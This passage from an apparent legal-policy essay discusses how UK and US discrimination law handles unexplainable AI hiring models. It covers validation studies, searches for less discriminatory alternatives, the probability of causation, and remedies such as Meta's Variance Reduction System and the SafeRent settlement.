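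Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, argue that the employer should need more than a correlation. Their essay takes the form of a judgment from the supreme court of a fictional US state inhabited by talking animals. The police department uses a model that predicts officers' performance and favours carnivores over herbivores, and nobody can explain either fact. The court works with four officers:

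| Officer | Group | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average. Officers who score 100 have an average performance of 100, and those who score 150 have an average of 150. The correlation is 0.45, which would be impressive for a hiring test. But the model only works out which group each officer belongs to. With a cut-off of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is better at the job.

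The fictional court therefore refuses to accept statistical proof alone. The department must show that the scores explain performance, for example by establishing why the factors with the most weight matter for police work. A preference for a particular pop song might be an acceptable factor if evidence showed that up-tempo music motivated officers to exercise and so made them better at chasing suspects. Grimmelmann and Westreich found a precedent in 1997 guidance from a US banking regulator, which accepted a variable in credit scoring if it was statistically related to repayment and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

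The danger they describe is real, but a statistical test would have revealed the problem with this model. Among the herbivores, Amy and Charles have the same score but perform very differently, and the same is true of Bert and Denise among the carnivores. The score therefore doesn't predict performance within either group. If the retailer's scores predict performance among Black staff and among white staff separately, the model must be doing more than detecting race.

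A model could predict performance within each group and still mark down everyone who seems to be Black. To check for this, an expert could remove the racial signal, as Karvonen and Marks did by editing the models' activations, and see whether the scores still predict performance. If they do, the retailer doesn't need the signal.

A duty to explain would also reward the retailer for a convincing explanation even if it was false, and interpretability methods can produce several incompatible explanations of the same network. Contrary to Grimmelmann and Westreich, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) argues that accountability doesn't require transparency because discrimination law can already deal with unfair algorithms. That seems right as long as courts examine the statistics closely enough to catch a model like the police department's.

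### Can accuracy excuse almost any model?

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) doubted that existing US law would catch discrimination that results from data mining. An employer chooses a legitimate goal, such as hiring staff who stay for at least a year, and software searches past records for whatever predicts it. They argued that because the software keeps only what predicts the goal, the resulting model will usually pass a criterion-related validation study. The employer then has to defend little more than its choice of goal.

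The difficulty is greatest when the model is accurate. Evolv, a company that built tools to predict staff turnover, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between an employee's home and workplace. Evolv stopped using distance, knowing that housing segregation could link it to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide when such a predictor is relevant enough to use despite its link with a protected group.

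This is a strong argument against treating accuracy as a complete defence, but a court can scrutinise an accuracy figure in at least four ways.

It can start with the target. Suppose the retailer trains a model to predict which staff will receive a high rating from their managers. It has 100 staff in each of two groups, and 60 in each do the job well, but the managers overlook more of the good workers in group B:

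| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 60 | 60 |
| Good workers with a high rating | 54 | 36 |
| Weaker workers with a high rating | 8 | 4 |
| All staff with a high rating | 62 | 40 |

A model that predicted these ratings perfectly would select 62 people from A and 40 from B, an impact ratio of 0.65. It would be 100% accurate against the ratings but only 79% accurate against the quality of the work, and it would miss 24 good workers in group B but only six in A. Checking each group separately would not reveal the problem, because good workers in both groups get high ratings more often than weaker ones do. To detect the problem, the retailer would need another measure of performance, such as till errors or sales on comparable shifts. That measure could be biased too, but if the two groups perform equally on several such measures and not on ratings, the ratings need their own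 justification.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a paper mill's validation study that compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. It did so partly because it thought the standard for the rankings was too vague to show what the supervisors had been judging.

Accuracy can also differ between groups. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who do a job well but have different backgrounds from the younger majority. If the records contain few of them, the software will learn mainly what predicts success among younger staff. Suppose 900 staff under 40 have a correlation of 0.3 between score and performance, and 100 older staff have a correlation of zero. If the two groups have similar averages and spreads, the correlation for all 1,000 is about 0.27, which is highly statistically significant, even though the cut-off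 selects among older applicants no better than chance.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* makes a related distinction between true differences among people, which UK law often allows a decision-maker to consider, and errors in estimating those differences. A retailer that shows only that its model is accurate overall has not shown which of the two caused the disparity.

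A third weakness appears when the employer applies the results to different people or jobs. The paper mill in *Albemarle* had studied experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, but gave its tests to new applicants who were younger and often not white. An AI model raises the same problem whenever the provider updates it, the retailer rewrites its instructions, or applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs. An employer that understood why its test worked could judge whether such a change mattered, but the retailer doesn't know why its model works, so it has to run the study again.

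Finally, a UK tribunal assessing proportionality considers how much the accuracy is worth. If the model raises the share of good hires from 60% to 62% and widens the racial gap by ten points, the tribunal can decide that the benefit is too small to justify the wider gap. US law has no separate step for this comparison. Once the employer has proved business necessity, the claimant has to produce a better alternative, so Barocas and Selbst's argument is stronger there.

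### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An accuracy figure counts a model's mistakes without recording who suffers them. Two models can therefore make the same number of mistakes and treat the groups quite differently. Suppose the retailer tests two models on records of 200 past staff, 40 of whom in each group were good workers, and has each model pick 50 people:

| | Model X | Model Y |
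|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 30 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Selected from group B | 20 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Good workers selected | 38 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Gap between groups | 10 points | 2 points |

Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It is common because CVs contain much overlapping information and no model predicts performance very well, so many different sets of mistakes are possible. Even retraining the same network from different starting values can change which applicants it rejects.

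This makes it possible to look for a *less discriminatory alternative* without knowing what causes the disparity:

1. Define the need, for example that at least 76% of the people selected turn out to be good workers.
2. Produce many candidates by changing the input data, the training, the instructions or the cut-off.
3. Test them on records that played no part in building them, and discard those that do not meet the need.
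4. Compare the disparities of those that remain, and choose the smallest.
5. Check the chosen candidate again on new applicants.

The last step matters because a long search will find some models that look good by luck. If 100 candidates all had a true gap of ten points, and each measurement had an independent standard error of three points, the best would typically show a gap of only two or three points. The effect of luck is usually smaller in practice because candidates tested on the same people tend to have similar measurement errors, but a second test will reveal it.

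*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that searches among linear models, which add up weighted features. Given a required level of performance, the method either finds a model with a smaller disparity or certifies that no such linear model exists for the data. Using consumer finance data, the paper shows that common ways of training models can produce unnecessary disparities. Such a certificate would help an employer as well as a claimant, but it does not cover neural networks.

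Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined the limits of such searches in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). Someone with hindsight can nearly always construct a better alternative on records of past decisions, so a court should not require an employer to have found it in advance. The paper also shows that finding the best model can be computationally intractable, and that the groups' characteristics limit what any model can achieve. For example, if 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are good workers, a model that selects the same number from each must make at least 20 mistakes, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Few hiring models are likely to be accurate enough for that limit to matter, and Laufer and colleagues found that simple searches often work well despite the theoretical limits.

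In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source software to build alternatives to lenders' credit scoring models. Some appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. The edit by Karvonen and Marks suggests that something similar is possible for language models, since it nearly eliminated the racial gaps while reducing general ability only slightly. But they did not measure whether the edited models chose better or worse workers, so an employer could still dispute that the alternative was equally effective.

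### Who has to search, and how far

A Title VII claimant must show that the employer refuses a better alternative, so an applicant has to find one without access to the model or the performance records. In Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional case, the lower court sympathises with claimants who must "improve on an algorithm" they neither built nor understand, but rules against them. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies using algorithms in areas like hiring, lending and housing should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Without that duty, an employer that never searches can argue that it never refused an alternative.

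In European law, necessity is part of the employer's defence. The Bulgarian equality body only had to point out that other companies managed without the pylons; it did not have to design a new meter. In *Naeem*, Lady Hale limited the tribunal's inquiry to alternatives that were obvious or that someone had suggested, but a claimant can suggest one quite easily. Gao and colleagues found large differences between models on the market, so an applicant could ask why the retailer did not use another.

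When the evidence on effectiveness is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the current model has a correlation with performance of 0.21 and the alternative has one of 0.20, each measured on a separate sample of 1,000 staff. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.06, so neither side can show which model is better. A US claimant who must prove that the alternative is equally effective may lose, while a UK retailer that must prove that its own model is necessary should lose, unless it has some other reason to prefer that model.

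Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* also treated cost and other burdens as relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective. Some alternatives cost so little that this should rarely matter. In the earlier example, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 reduces the gap at that step from 14 points to six, and recruiters have to read 48 more applications for every 200 that arrive. A court can directly compare the reduction in the gap with the extra reading.

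The retailer should search among the things it controls, such as the choice of product, the instructions, the cut-off and whether recruiters see the scores. Usually only the provider can retrain or edit the model, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. A small shop might reasonably rely on the provider's search and check the results on its own applicants. A national chain that screens hundreds of thousands of people has less excuse for stopping at the first model that worked.

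### Choosing a model because its disparity is smaller

Such a search requires looking at results by race, which creates its own legal risk. The risk is clearest when individual scores are changed. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Under UK law, giving someone a worse result because of race is also direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions. The retailer therefore could not keep Model X and add five points to the score of every applicant in group B.

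Replacing Model X with Model Y is different, because Model Y applies to everyone and does not need anyone's race as an input. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law* finds no general rule in UK law against considering protected characteristics when building a model, though it notes the lack of official guidance. In *Homer*, Lady Hale required a remedy that was itself non-discriminatory. She referred to Edwards, the train operator, whose employer could have made arrangements for single parents of either sex.

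Model Y will reject some people whom Model X would have selected. Lord Hope considered a similar objection in *Homer*. He thought that reversing almost any discriminatory rule will seem to disadvantage somebody, and that this alone did not justify keeping the rule. If the models are equally accurate, it is also hard to see why an applicant would be entitled to the one that happens to favour them.

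US law is less settled. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* asks courts and agencies to confirm that employers may use certain techniques to reduce disparities without committing intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricts discarding test results because of race. Yet Title VII requires employers to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparate impact, and they cannot do that without comparing disparities. It is safest to compare models before any real applicant has received a score, because nobody has a result to lose yet.

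### When the missing explanation should matter

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades. Controlled trials show that it helps prevent relapses, but scientists still do not agree on how it works. Drug regulators require good evidence that a medicine works and is acceptably safe, but not a known mechanism. Withdrawing lithium because its mechanism is unknown would make little sense, and the same reasoning supports letting an employer defend a model it has tested but can't explain.

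The comparison also shows how much testing the retailer would need. A drug trial randomly assigns the treatment to patients like those who will receive it, and measures an outcome that matters to them. Doctors then monitor patients on lithium because the effective dose is close to a toxic one. A typical validation study of a hiring model has no random assignment, excludes everyone the model rejected and may rely on managers' ratings. A patient usually consents to the drug and hopes to benefit from it, whereas a rejected applicant bears the harm while the retailer gets the benefit. That is a reason to ask for better evidence from the retailer than from a drug company, but employers commonly offer much less.

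The inability to explain a model should therefore not defeat a justification if the retailer has done the following:

- tested the current version on its own applicants or people very like them, for the jobs in question;
- checked the measure of performance for bias;
- shown that the scores predict performance within each group, and by enough to matter;
- looked for alternatives with a smaller disparity and adopted any that worked as well.

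The lack of an explanation should count against the retailer when its defence depends on a claim that only an explanation could support. For example, a correlation between the model's scores and sales does not prove that the model measures reliability. To extend the model from shop assistants to warehouse staff without a new study, the retailer needs a reason to think that the same scores will predict success in a different job. A drug company that altered a molecule could not rely on the old trials without showing that the change made no difference. Similarly, a retailer whose provider has retrained the model needs either that kind of proof or a new validation study.

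## From group statistics to individual claims and remedies

If the retailer cannot justify its model, a court has to decide what to do for the people the model rejected. In the original hiring example, the software selected 30% of applicants from group A but 84 of the 400 from group B. At group A's rate, it would have selected 120 from group B, 36 more than it did. The figures don't show which of group B's 316 rejected applicants would have been among those 36.

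### The chance that one rejection belongs to the shortfall

If the system caused the whole shortfall, 36 of the 316 rejections would not have happened without it. If the court knows nothing else about a rejected applicant, the chance that the applicant is one of those 36 is 36 ÷ 316, or about 11%.

Epidemiologists get the same figure from a formula they use to ask whether, say, a chemical caused a particular worker's cancer. The *probability of causation* is the share of cases in an exposed group that would not have occurred without the exposure. Here the cases are rejections. If R₁ is group B's rejection rate, R₀ is the rate it would otherwise have had, and RR is R₁ ÷ R₀, then:

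> probability of causation = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

With R₁ at 0.79 and R₀ at 0.70, RR is about 1.13 and the result is again 11%.

A civil claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. When the probability of causation is calculated from relative risk, it exceeds 50% only if the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a US appeals court relied on this to reject claims that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, because no study showed that it more than doubled the risk.

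Few rejected job applicants could pass that test. The software rejects 70% of group A, so even if it rejected everyone in group B, RR would be only 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43, and the probability of causation would be 30%. An employer could therefore reject everyone in a group and still argue that no individual member had probably lost a place.

### What the 11% assumes

The calculation takes group A's rate as the rate group B would have had without the system's effect. It also assumes that the system never helped anyone in group B who would otherwise have failed. Changing either assumption changes the answer:

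| Assumption | Rejections due to the system | Share of the 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Group B would have matched group A's 30%, and the system helped nobody in group B | 36 | 11% |
| Six of the nine points reflect experience that the retailer may lawfully count | 12 | 4% |
| The retailer has only 264 places, so equal rates would be 26.4% for both groups | 22 | 7% |
| The system also selected 24 people from group B who would otherwise have failed | 60 | 19% |
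| Everyone it selected from group B would otherwise have failed | 120 | 38% |

The last two rows show how the formula can understate the true share. It counts the net loss, so each person the system helped cancels out one it harmed in the count. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that the number of excess cases can be smaller than the number of people whom an exposure harmed.

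For example, in Gao and colleagues' name tests of GPT-3.5-turbo, the formula would miss nearly half of the Black-named applications that the model rejected because of the name, since the model also rejected many white-named applications because of the name.

The 11% is also an average over very different applicants. Someone who scored 69 against a cut-off of 70 has a better case than someone who scored 15. An expert could refine the estimate by running the rejected applications through several replacement models that the retailer could lawfully use. The expert would need more than one because equally accurate models often select different people. An applicant selected by 40 out of 50 replacements has probably lost a place, while one selected by none probably has not.

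### Claimants who ride on other people's claims

A rejected applicant can still establish liability under Lady Hale's approach in *Essop*. The cut-off caused all 316 rejections, even though only 36 of those applicants would have gone through had the groups' rates been equal. The Home Office objected that "undeserving" claimants could "coat tail" on the deserving ones.

The judgment, as published by Employment Cases Update, gives two answers besides the employer's right to prove that the candidate failed for an unrelated reason. First, the Equality Act requires a comparison between people in materially similar circumstances, and someone who skipped the preparation is not in the same position as someone who worked hard and finished the test. Second, the employer may be able to justify the test, which is easier the less the test disadvantages the group.

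These answers deal with people who failed through their own conduct, but they do less about applicants who did everything properly and would still have been rejected under any reasonable system. In the first row of the table, 280 of the 316 applicants are in that position. They can establish that the practice was unlawful and that it rejected them, but they lost nothing they would otherwise have had, so the remedy has to differ between them and the other 36.

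US courts handle the same uncertainty with a presumption. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government sued a trucking company that employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The government used these figures and more than 40 individual accounts to prove a general policy of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held that courts should then presume each unsuccessful applicant had been rejected because of the policy, unless the company proved it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person.

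In *Robinson v. Metro-North* (2001), a federal appeals court described a similar sequence for disparate impact. Members of the group show that the unlawful practice affected them, and the employer can defeat an individual claim by proving it had a legitimate reason for the decision.

An opaque model makes it harder for the retailer to prove that it would have rejected an applicant anyway. The retailer can still show that the applicant lacked a licence the job required by law. But it cannot rely on the applicant's low score, because using the score is the unlawful practice, and it has no other record of why the software rejected that person. Its best evidence would be that acceptable replacement models also reject the applicant.

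### When statistics were not enough: *McCleskey v. Kemp*

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study, led by the law professor David Baldus, of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Baldus found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

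In 1987 the Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. He had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and Justice Powell held that a pattern across the state did not prove it.

Justice Brennan's dissent used what amounts to the probability of causation. In the middle range of cases, where McCleskey's fell, juries had imposed death in 34% of cases with white victims and 14% of cases with Black victims. The formula gives (34 − 14) ÷ 34, or 59%, as the share of defendants sentenced to death for killing white people who would have been spared had their victims been Black. McCleskey lost even though his statistics passed the threshold that a rejected job applicant cannot reach.

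The McCleskey ruling has limited force against a claim about a practice. Powell himself distinguished employment cases, in which fewer people make the decisions, fewer factors matter, and the employer can explain its decisions. Georgia's sentences came from many juries hearing different cases, whereas the retailer's software applies one procedure to everybody. An indirect discrimination claimant also doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which McCleskey's statistics failed to establish.

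### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Philosophers have long asked why a court should hesitate to rely on a statistic that makes a claim more likely true than not. L. Jonathan Cohen gave one example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. If the organiser sues one spectator at random, the chance that this person owes the entrance fee is 50.1%, yet most people think the organiser should lose.

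In the other well-known puzzle, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. The driver saw only that the bus was blue, and one company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. Laurence Tribe used this example in 1971, adapting a Massachusetts case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). In that case, the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on the street, but the court held that this was not enough to show the bus was its own.

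Philosophers disagree about what is missing:

- **A causal connection.** Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence should be causally connected to the fact it is meant to prove. A witness says the bus belonged to the company because she saw it. The company's market share has no such connection to this accident.
- **Sensitivity.** David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out in 2012 that the rodeo statistics would have been the same if this spectator had paid. They traced the importance of this to incentives: if a court would hold people liable whether or not they paid, the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to pay.
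- **Normal support.** Martin Smith argued that if a witness turns out to be wrong, something must explain the mistake, such as poor light or a lie. If the spectator turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain, because 499 people did.

Frederick Schauer, among others, has replied that all evidence is statistical, since we trust witnesses only because people like them are usually right. On that view, a court that ignores an 80% chance makes more mistakes than one that acts on it.

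A claim about a practice largely avoids these objections, because the selection rates are a record of what the practice did. If the software had treated the groups alike, the rates would probably have been closer together. The practice therefore caused the figures, provided the claimant has ruled out other explanations. The retailer can also avoid liability by changing its software, whereas the spectator had already paid, which was all that was required. Smith's account is harder to reconcile with such a claim, since a gap that arose by pure chance would need no special explanation either. But the same objection would apply to most statistical proof in medicine, and a court can respond by asking for a larger sample.

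Compensating individuals raises the blue bus puzzle in reverse. In the blue bus case, the court knows who was harmed but not who caused the harm. Here it knows who applied the unlawful practice but not which applicants would have done better without it. An error about one applicant sends some of the money to the wrong people rather than making an innocent company liable, which is a reason to relax the usual standard of proof as long as the total is right.

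### Dividing the loss

Suppose each lost place was worth $1,000, so the software did $36,000 of damage. If every applicant had to prove a personal loss on the balance of probabilities using the group figures alone, the retailer would pay nothing. If the court presumed a loss for all 316 and the retailer could not rebut it, the retailer would pay $316,000, almost nine times the damage. If the applicants shared $36,000 equally, each would get about $114. Only this third approach makes the retailer pay the amount of the damage, but it also compensates 280 people who would not have got a place anyway.

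In 1995 more than 26,000 people took the Chicago fire department's written test, and the city first hired at random from those who scored 89 or above. A court found that this cut-off had an unjustified disparate impact on Black applicants. More than 6,000 Black applicants had passed with lower scores without being hired, far more than the number of jobs the group had lost. The remedy in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* eventually required the city to hire 111 of them and to share money among the others. Most members of the group had around a 2% chance of having lost a job, and the remedy did not require anyone to establish which of them had.

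UK tribunals can reach a similar result one claimant at a time by awarding each a percentage of their loss equal to the chance they lost. They can also compensate for injury to feelings. But if the employer did not apply the practice in order to discriminate, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards any money. Title VII is narrower because it allows back pay and hiring orders in disparate impact cases but limits damages for distress and punitive damages to cases of intentional discrimination.

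Individual assessment is worth the expense when the loss is large and the records are good, as with a senior job that had three finalists. For thousands of screening decisions, it could easily cost more than the $114.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Compensation does nothing for the next applicant. A court can also order a change in results, and the leading US example concerns Meta's system for choosing who sees housing advertisements. The Justice Department alleged that the system relied partly on users' sex and race and showed advertisements to an audience that differed from the one eligible to see them. Meta denied liability and settled in June 2022. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

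The more important term required Meta to build what became its Variance Reduction System. The settlement defines the variance for an advertisement as half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the *impressions*, meaning the times the advertisement appeared on someone's screen:

> variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivered share |

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points. The eligible shares are weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each user saw in the previous 30 days.

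While an advertisement is running, the system measures the variance and tries to reduce it by raising or lowering Meta's bids to show the advertisement to particular users. The part that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user, but not the user's race or sex. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but uses both only to measure the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, its effect is the same as if it had used race and sex directly.

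The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets out the main targets. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports how Meta did from May to August 2024. For housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the results were:

| Variance | Share of advertisements required | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
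| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though sometimes by a small margin. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, found that in another period 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race, against a required 80.1%. It recalculated these results from totals that Meta supplied, so it could check the arithmetic but had little means of checking the totals.

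### What the targets left out

An outside test supports the main result. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, researchers bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery with the system on, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is. A simpler figure also supports the result. An advertisement for a hair product went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

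The system had drawbacks for both advertisers and users. On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers and lawyers call this *levelling down*, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses and the other group gains nothing.

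The settlement's targets do not prevent it, since they set no minimum for the number of people reached. They also count impressions instead of people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gets a perfect score if half the eligible audience is female. Each advertisement counts equally, however many impressions it receives. Using Meta's data on political advertising as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, which the race target would allow, could exempt 79% of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this.

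The targets treat sex and race separately, so they can also miss the exclusion of a group defined by both. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An advertisement shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, has zero variance for both sex and race, even though no Black woman sees it.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, without binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was still 55–60% Black and its variance stayed above 10%. The technology was apparently much the same, so the difference probably lay in how strongly Meta applied it. The civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will", and this result gives his view some support.

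Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026), published the month before, describes the system as still in use. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report on them.

### SafeRent: taking the score away

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued SafeRent, a company that uses software to score prospective tenants and tell landlords whether to accept them. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the claimants' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, the score put Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers at a disadvantage. As a partial explanation, the claimants said the score counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored the vouchers, through which public authorities pay on average more than 73% of the rent. In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed against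 SafeRent even though it is not a landlord.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the lawyers. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) divides what remains after expenses into shares for two groups, one of voucher holders and one of Black and Hispanic voucher holders. People who qualified for both received one and a half shares. The groups were defined as people who lost housing "because of their SafeRent Score", but claimants only had to submit evidence of a voucher and, for the second group, a signed statement of race or ethnicity. They did not have to prove that a landlord would otherwise have accepted them.

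For five years, SafeRent also may not give landlords a score or recommendation for voucher holders unless an agreed outside organisation has found the score valid for that group. Unless a landlord certifies that an applicant has no voucher, SafeRent supplies only the underlying information. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) keeps the case under the court's supervision during that period.

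This remedy stops SafeRent's score from further harming voucher holders, whatever produced the disparity, but it does not guarantee that they will fare better. The agreement still lets SafeRent pass on ordinary credit scores from other companies, and Cohen Milstein cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers and 725 for white consumers. A landlord who relies on those scores instead could reproduce much of the disparity. The agreed changes also set no target for how many voucher holders landlords accept, so SafeRent could comply fully while the disparity remained.

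### Correcting a disparity whose cause stays unknown

The four remedies ask the court to find out different things, and each leaves something unrepaired:

| Remedy | What the court must estimate | What it may leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for each person | That person's chance under a lawful practice | The practice itself |
| Shared compensation | The group's total loss | The practice, and differences between members' losses |
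| An order to reach a measured outcome | The disparity, repeatedly | Whatever the measure omits |
| Withdrawal of the system | Whether the system caused an unjustified disparity | Any disparity in what replaces it |

None of them requires knowing the mechanism. Meta's system shows that repeated measurement and adjustment can reduce a disparity without anyone tracing how the original model produced it. Partial knowledge of the cause can also mislead. In the earlier example of employment dates and postcodes, an engineer who removed only the dates would have achieved nothing, and measuring the result would have shown this immediately.

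But a correction that nobody understands needs checking again whenever the model or the applicants change, as does a validation study of an unexplained model. If engineers knew that a gap came from one faulty field in the application form, they could fix the field and have some reason to expect the gap to stay closed. Meta's targets ran for a fixed term, but its delivery algorithm will keep changing.

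Corrections are also harder to test and make in hiring than in advertising. Meta can measure thousands of impressions in a day and adjust an advertisement's delivery while it is still running. The retailer would need about 420 new applicants from each group for a fall in the gap from nine points to three to equal two standard deviations. It can get earlier evidence by running old applications through the new model, but that won't show how recruiters will respond to the new scores. It also can't copy Meta's method by raising some applicants' scores until the groups match, because Title VII forbids adjusting test scores by race. It would have to change the model, the cut-off or the process for everyone.

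An order against the retailer could avoid the weaknesses of Meta's settlement by counting people instead of events, setting a minimum number of interviews, and requiring a new test after each update. The minimum would prevent the retailer from closing the gap by interviewing fewer people from group A. If the gap persists after the retailer has tried the changes it can make, withdrawing the model is the better remedy, provided the court also measures the disparity in whatever replaces it.

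## Whether liability for unexplained effects is fair and constitutional

A court could make the retailer share out $36,000 or withdraw its model even though the company meant no harm and may have taken every reasonable precaution. Some opponents of disparate impact law think this is unfair to the company. Others think the law pushes companies to discriminate on purpose, an objection that has become a constitutional argument in the United States.

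### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). City rules reserved promotion for the highest scorers, and all ten people in line for the vacant lieutenant posts were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit.

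Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, had dyslexia, so he had paid a neighbour to read the textbooks onto tape and studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The city had discarded the exam results because of the race of those who did well, which was intentional discrimination. Fear of a disparate impact suit could excuse the decision only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose. The impact ratio of 0.54 for Black candidates was enough to start a claim, but the city would lose only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally good alternative. The majority found no strong evidence of either.

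Justice Kennedy added that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. This favours a retailer that compares models before using any of them. A retailer that has already scored a thousand applicants and then discards the scores because of the racial gap is in New Haven's position. If it had never validated the model, it would have a better excuse for discarding the scores than New Haven did, because New Haven had evidence that its exams were job-related.

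Justice Scalia joined the majority but thought it had postponed the harder question of whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He wrote that the law places "a racial thumb on the scales", because employers must look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids the government to discriminate by race, so he doubted that Congress could require private employers to do so. The law might survive as an evidentiary tool that helps to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but Scalia suspected that it was too broad for this, because it gives employers no good-faith defence.

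New Haven's fear had a basis. After the ruling, a Black firefighter named Michael Briscoe brought a disparate impact suit over the weight the exam gave its written part, and a federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2011.

### Does liability produce quotas?

Nearly every way of choosing people selects some groups at higher rates than others, and defending such a gap in court is expensive. The cheapest protection may be to equalize the rates. The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, did something like this in 1981, when it began reporting scores on its aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant could then have the same reported score with quite different raw scores. More than 30 states adopted the method before Congress banned it in 1991.

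AI makes such an adjustment easier to hide. A provider could train a model to select every group at the same rate, and nobody could find this quota in the model's parameters, just as nobody can find the source of an unexplained disparity there.

But a quota protects an employer poorly, because it is itself intentional discrimination under Title VII, and since *Connecticut v. Teal* an employer can't excuse a discriminatory test by balancing its final totals. The threat of liability may also be smaller than those who make this argument suppose. The law professor Michael Selmi found in 2006 that claimants won about a fifth to a quarter of the reported disparate impact cases he examined. That doesn't rule out quotas, since employers may settle or adjust their hiring long before a judgment, and those that use quotas have reason to hide them. A name test could expose a model that adds points for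 race, as several hiring audits suggest some models do, although nobody has shown that fear of liability is the reason.

The argument therefore supports a strict ban on adjusting individual outcomes and a justification defence that employers can meet in practice. It gives weaker support for abolishing the liability, because an employer with good evidence for its test does not need a quota.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

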